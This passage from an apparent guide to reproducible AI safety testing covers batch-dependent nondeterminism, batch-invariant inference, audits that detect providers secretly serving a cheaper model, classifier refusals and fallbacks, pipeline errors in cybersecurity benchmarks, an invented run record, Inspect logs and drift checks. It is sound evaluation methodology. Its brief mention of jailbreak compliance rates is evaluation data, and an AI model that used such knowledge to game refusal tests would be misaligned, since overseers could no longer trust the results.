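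Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. They ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and counted how often the top-scoring token changed across 32,640 positions:

| Number format | Smallest observed change in the gap between the top two scores | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
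| float32 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 |

Running the text alone twice never changed a token. In another float16 run, all 62 token changes occurred in the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

At the bfloat16 rate of 0.98% per token, a 100-token reply would change in at least one place about 63% of the time if each token changed independently. On mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a small model's replies differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. Many such differences would not affect a security test, since a reply that opens with "Sorry" instead of "I'm sorry" can still be a refusal. Batching and the judge errors may still explain some of the label changes that Larsen saw at temperature 0.

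The effect can also disappear at some input lengths and batch sizes. With inputs of 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps between the top two scores changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none changed in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, none changed at any of the three batch sizes, so an evaluator who checked repeatability only at that length would wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same output.

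Fixing the random seed doesn't remove differences between greedy runs, because greedy decoding makes no random draws. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that these runs can still differ with a fixed seed and the usual determinism settings turned on.

### Batch-invariant computation

Batch-invariant software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It is slower because it can no longer pick the fastest way to split each sum. A summary of the Thinking Machines work on OpenAI's forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with the standard version of vLLM and only one with the batch-invariant version. A test job took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version instead of 26, or about 62% longer.

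LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version of deterministic inference for SGLang, another program for running models. In 50 trials with Qwen3 8B, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode gave only one output per prompt.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Beta | Available from version 0.5.3 |
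| How to switch it on | Set VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 | Start the server with --enable-deterministic-inference |
| Models | Validated on a list that includes Llama 3.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 | Only models without mixture-of-experts layers, as of September 2025 |
| Cost in speed | Some, with no figure given | 34% longer on average with the two faster attention backends |

The current version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists support for NVIDIA GPUs from compute capability 8.0 (the A100 generation), AMD Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware. An earlier version listed H100-class GPUs as the minimum, so whether batch-invariant mode works on a given machine depends on the vLLM version. The page's list of validated models does not yet include Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8, so an evaluator who uses either should send the same prompts at several batch sizes and input lengths and compare the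 replies.

Batch invariance can make sampled text repeatable too. LMSYS describes a method that adds a number gᵢ to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i that maximises zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Each uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes from the seed. Sampling with these numbers picks each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling at temperature T, but the same seed always gives the same numbers and therefore the same text.

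Two alternatives avoid the special software. Running the model in float32 produced no changes in the test above, but used roughly twice the memory and computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained a small model to widen the gap between its top two scores. The share of differing replies fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Repeatable output makes it easier to trace a fault or confirm that a change in the prompt caused a change in the reply. It can also hide borderline prompts. When the scores for refusing and complying are nearly tied, a deterministic server may always refuse, while the production server, with ordinary batching, may sometimes comply. Tests of a deployed product should therefore also run under its normal load.

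### One model name, different servers

A batch-invariant server can still give different text after a software update or a move to another GPU. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate, for example, differed between Roig's AMD and NVIDIA servers, possibly because one ran inference software that was two months older. Anyone can serve an open model, and providers choose their own precision, default settings and system prompts.

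*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) compared providers of Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B on OpenRouter. Of the 36 services that the researchers could classify, 10 used weights at about 4 bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The other 26 could still differ in ways the providers did not document. An earlier study by the same company found that one model developer's own service applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which discourages the model from reusing words.

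The paper's main purpose is to detect a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor downloads the advertised open weights and uses them to score every reply:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the t-th token under the advertised model (minus the logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ when the token is sampled from that model. Honest providers' settings shift the scores of all replies together, so the auditor first picks the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. Replies that still score above 3 probably came from a different model.

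With 200 requests and a tenth of the replies replaced, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated cases. On the 26 ordinary services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. But even with 400 requests, it never detected when Qwen3.8 27B was replaced by the previous release from the developer's own platform, with both running at default settings. A service that passes the audit may still be running a different model.

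These comparisons cover text and do not measure how much refusal or injection rates vary between providers. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor way to check for those differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored close to the originals on four general benchmarks, but in Kaya's tests the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreak prompts at a rate 10 percentage points lower than the original. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether a 4-bit copy can be recognised from its text depends on the model and the prompts.

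A hosted model can also change over time. In one documented case, Google rerouted Gemini 3.5 Flash requests, and most of the model names in Jordan's study did not point to a fixed snapshot. The size of such changes is harder to measure from outside. The two Arena-Hard runs three months apart disagreed on about 19% of prompts, but a single rerun is not enough to tell how much of that came from a changed model and how much from ordinary variation in the replies and the judge.

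### Counting refusals from a classifier

A refusal from a hosted model may come from a separate classifier, as in Jordan's tests. Anthropic lists three forms of refusal on its API: a classifier's decision, an error when the input fails validation, and an ordinary reply in which the model declines.

Claude Opus 5.5 returns a classifier refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the classifier acts before the model produces any output, the content is empty. A script that checks only for errors would then pass an empty string to the grader, which might label it harmless, incoherent or a refusal.

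Operators can set a fallback so that another Claude model answers requests the classifier declines. According to Anthropic, this happens automatically for the Fable models in Claude's own apps, but API customers have to configure it. An API test without a fallback can therefore show more refusals than an app user would see.

| Outcome | How to recognise it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its reply | Normal stop reason, text that declines | Refusal by the model |
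| The classifier stops the request, no fallback | Stop reason "refusal", no text | Refusal by the service, with its category |
| The classifier stops a reply partway | Stop reason "refusal", partial text | Refusal by the service, with the partial text graded separately |
| A fallback model answers | Another model's name in the response | Refusal by the first model's classifier, with the reply graded as the product's answer |
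| The service rejects the input | Status 400 | Block if the content caused it, failed test if a setting did |
| Rate limit or timeout | Error | No result; retry and record |

Anthropic advises developers to discard partial text, but an evaluator should keep it, because a user watching the reply appear may already have read something harmful or private.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests. The classifier stops 80 of them, and the model refuses 60 of the other 120. The service refuses 70% of all requests, and the model refuses 50% of those the classifier lets through. If the service instead sends the 80 stopped requests to a fallback model, which refuses 70 of them, users see a refusal 65% of the time. All three rates are correct, but the 50% doesn't show what the model would do without a classifier, because the classifier probably removed the most obviously harmful requests.

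Fallbacks can also spoil repeated runs. After a fallback model takes over a conversation, the API can send later turns straight to it for about an hour without trying the requested model. The API recognises the conversation by a hash (a short code computed from the text), so if an evaluator repeats a scripted conversation within that hour, it might also go straight to the fallback model. If the classifier acts partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so two models write one reply. Without streaming, the fallback model starts the reply again. To measure the requested model, an evaluator should leave fallbacks off.

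One of the classifier's refusal categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, whether or not the question is harmful. A "reasoning" field in a required JSON format is enough to trigger it, so a test that asks for this field could record refusals of harmless questions.

### How the pipeline changed cybersecurity scores

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited the complete process behind eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested 10 models on 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, most of them about security knowledge and threat analysis. They describe a score as the result of five steps:

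score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions, P writes the prompts, I runs model m on them, E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades. A mistake in any step can change the score of an unchanged model. The audit found 15 kinds of failure, several of which moved a score by more than 80 points:

| Choice | Model | Score with the first option | Score with the second option |
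|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first line break, or generate to the end | Qwen3.6 35B | 0% | 85.9% |
| Allow 5 output tokens, or 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Require an exact match, or only a matching start | Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Leave out unreadable answers, or count them as wrong | Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Read the answer from the text, or compare the probabilities of the choices | Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 86.6% |

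In the second row, the host rejected every request with a limit below 16 tokens. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match correct answers. In the fourth row, the script could read only two of Gemma's 1,000 answers, and both were correct.

Temperature caused one of the failures. The paper that introduced the CyberMetric benchmark specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released script in effect uses greedy decoding. Primus-Merged's scores under the two settings differed by 40 points, and 274 of 500 questions changed between right and wrong. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether the model followed the required answer format.

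When the researchers used consistent settings across all eight benchmarks where possible, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one ranking. On one benchmark, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked higher tended to rank lower afterward.

Most of the largest gaps came from one broken step affecting one model, and typical effects were often much smaller. The choice between reading answers and comparing probabilities changed the median affected model's score by 2.8 points. The audit did not repeat its runs, so it gives no estimate of how much scores normally vary between identical runs. It also tested knowledge rather than safety, but the same mechanical faults could affect a security test, where an empty or unreadable reply is easy to mistake for a safe one.

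Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each benchmark, 72 in all, and could not reproduce 44 of them from the documentation alone. They also switched off the hosts' content filters for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so someone who repeats the work with the default filters may get refusals that did not occur in the original runs.

### A filled-in run record

A run record should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and to see which parts they cannot repeat. This invented example covers one refusal test of 200 harmful requests, with five replies to each, on a local and a hosted model. The short codes are the first characters of file hashes, which change if any character in the file changes.

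| Field | Local run | Hosted run |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Qwen3 8B, repository commit 4e1b | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Weight hash | 7c09 | Unavailable |
| Chat template hash | b83d | Unavailable |
| Precision | bfloat16, not quantized | Undisclosed |
| Engine or provider | SGLang 0.5.3, deterministic mode | Anthropic's API, no gateway |
| Hardware | One H100 with 80 GB | Undisclosed |
| Configured window | 32,768 tokens | Provider's default |
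| Date and time (UTC) | 2 December 2026, 09:10 to 09:34 | 2 December 2026, 10:05 to 11:20 |
| Requested settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, top-k off, reasoning off, limit of 1,024 tokens | High effort, limit of 64,000 tokens, no streaming, no fallback |
| Applied settings | Same, from the server's log | None returned |
| Returned fingerprint | Not applicable | None returned; response IDs stored |
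| Seed | 1 to 5, one per repeat | None sent |
| Full prompts | Final strings, file hash 51fa | Complete requests, file hash c2e6 |
| Input and output tokens | 41,300 and 187,600 | 44,900 and 912,400 |
| Grader | gpt-oss-20b, weight hash 20d7, instructions version 3 | Same |
| Stop reasons | 996 finished, 4 reached the limit | 688 finished, 2 reached the limit, 310 classifier refusals |
| Refusals written by the model | 853 | 240 |
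| Errors and retries | None | 6 rate-limit errors, all answered on retry |
| Raw outputs | Private store, file hash e91a | Private store, file hash 08bd |

The hosted column gives a refusal rate of 55.0% for the service (550 of 1,000 attempts) or 34.9% for the replies that the model finished (240 of 688). If a report gave only one of these percentages, the reader would not know which it was.

The record lists requested and applied settings separately because a server may ignore a setting without warning. The token counts can reveal a shortened prompt. A fingerprint is a code that some providers return to identify the server configuration behind a reply. If it changes between two runs, something on the server changed, but an unchanged fingerprint doesn't rule out a new filter in front of the model.

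The raw outputs are probably the most valuable part of the record. An evaluator can rescore them with a new grader or a new rule for unreadable answers, without having to ask whether the model has changed since the run.

### How Inspect stores a run

A harness is a program that sends the prompts, collects the replies, runs the grader and saves the results. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every task. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents the log's fields, which include the model and its settings, the dataset, the grader, package versions, the code's git commit, token use, errors and retries. The log also records whether the code had uncommitted changes, in which case the commit alone would not reproduce the run.

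By default, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The --log-model-api option, described in UK AISI's *Log Files*, keeps all of them. This is worth the disk space for a hosted model, because the raw response may contain a field that the harness does not yet process. For example, UK AISI's *Fallbacks* page states that when a fallback model answers, the API does not report why the first model declined, but Anthropic's current example response includes the refusal category.

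If an evaluator corrects a grade, Inspect keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. It can also export the run's configuration to a file and start a new run from that file. The new run uses the same settings, but it cannot restore an earlier version of a hosted model.

Inspect has no dedicated fields for a weight hash, a template hash or the GPU, so an evaluator has to add these to the log's metadata. The package versions in the log are those installed on the machine that runs Inspect, so if vLLM runs on another server, its version belongs in the metadata too.

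By default, Inspect grades items that a classifier refused and typically gives them a score of zero, the same as a failed attempt. In a test of hacking ability, this would make the model appear less able than it is, while in a test of whether an agent completes harmful tasks, the classifier's refusals would be mistaken for the model's own. The option `--fail-on-refusal` marks these items as errors instead. On its own it stops the whole run at the first refusal, so UK AISI suggests combining it with `--no-fail-on-error`.

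### Detecting drift with repeated prompts

An evaluator can detect changes in a hosted model by sending it the same set of prompts at regular intervals with the same settings. The set should include some prompts that the model always refuses, some that it always answers and many borderline ones, where small changes will probably show up first. Running the set twice on the first day shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed on purpose.

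Because the prompts stay fixed, only the variation within each prompt matters. With 100 prompts, 10 replies to each and the within-prompt variance of 0.05 from the earlier example, the difference between two dates has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 2.0 points

A shift of 5 points would be easy to detect. The evaluator should also compare individual prompts, since opposite changes can cancel out. Weekly checks for a year at the 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms even if the model never changed, so the evaluator should repeat the run after an alarm before reporting an update.

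A confirmed shift in results may still come from the judge, especially if the judge is a hosted model. The evaluator can check this by having the current judge grade the stored replies from the first run. If the labels have changed, the judge has drifted; otherwise, the cause lies in the model, its filters or the server. Keeping the prompts private makes it less likely that a developer will train on them, which would change the results for those prompts without changing the model's general behaviour.

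### Identical text, the same rate or the same conclusion

| Setup | Realistic goal |
|---|---|
| Local model, same hardware and software, batch-invariant mode | Identical text |
| Same weights and precision on other hardware or another engine version | Same rate within error |
| Hosted model, fixed snapshot, same provider and filters, rerun within days | Same rate within error |
| Hosted model under a name that can move, or another provider | Same conclusion, if the original effect was large |

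Comparing output hashes is enough to check whether outputs are identical. Even without batch invariance, a local model can produce identical text if it processes one request at a time on the same machine with the same software, as in the control runs by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty.

To show that two runs have the same rate, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 3 percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference must then lie within 3 points of zero. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large change. Rates should usually stay close when the hardware changes, as they did in most of Roig's comparisons.

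A rerun can reproduce a conclusion, such as "model A refuses more harmful requests than model B", without reproducing the exact refusal rates. If A refuses 90% and B refuses 60%, the conclusion would probably hold after a change of provider, though an error in the pipeline could still reverse it. When the gap is small, the conclusion can fail even if both rates are closely reproduced. If A refuses 81% and B refuses 80%, a 1-point change in each could reverse their order.

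### Sharing records without harmful text or secrets

Most of a run record is safe to publish: the settings, versions, hashes, counts and grading rules. Listing each prompt's grades under a random ID lets others make paired comparisons without seeing the prompts. Attack texts, harmful replies and private data can stay in a store that named researchers may apply to use. Those researchers can use the published file hashes to confirm that they received the original files.

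Berriche and colleagues' harness can export overall scores and pipeline settings to a shared repository of evaluation results without including the content of individual questions.

The evaluator has to choose which part of an Inspect log to share. The header contains the configuration and overall results without the individual items, but it can also include a private server address or notes in the metadata. The shorter "sample summaries" still contain the text of each prompt.

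Hashes do not protect short secrets. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so anyone can hash them all and look for a match. A random ID avoids this problem because it carries no information about the text. For leak tests, the simplest protection is to use invented secrets, so that a published log cannot expose a real one.
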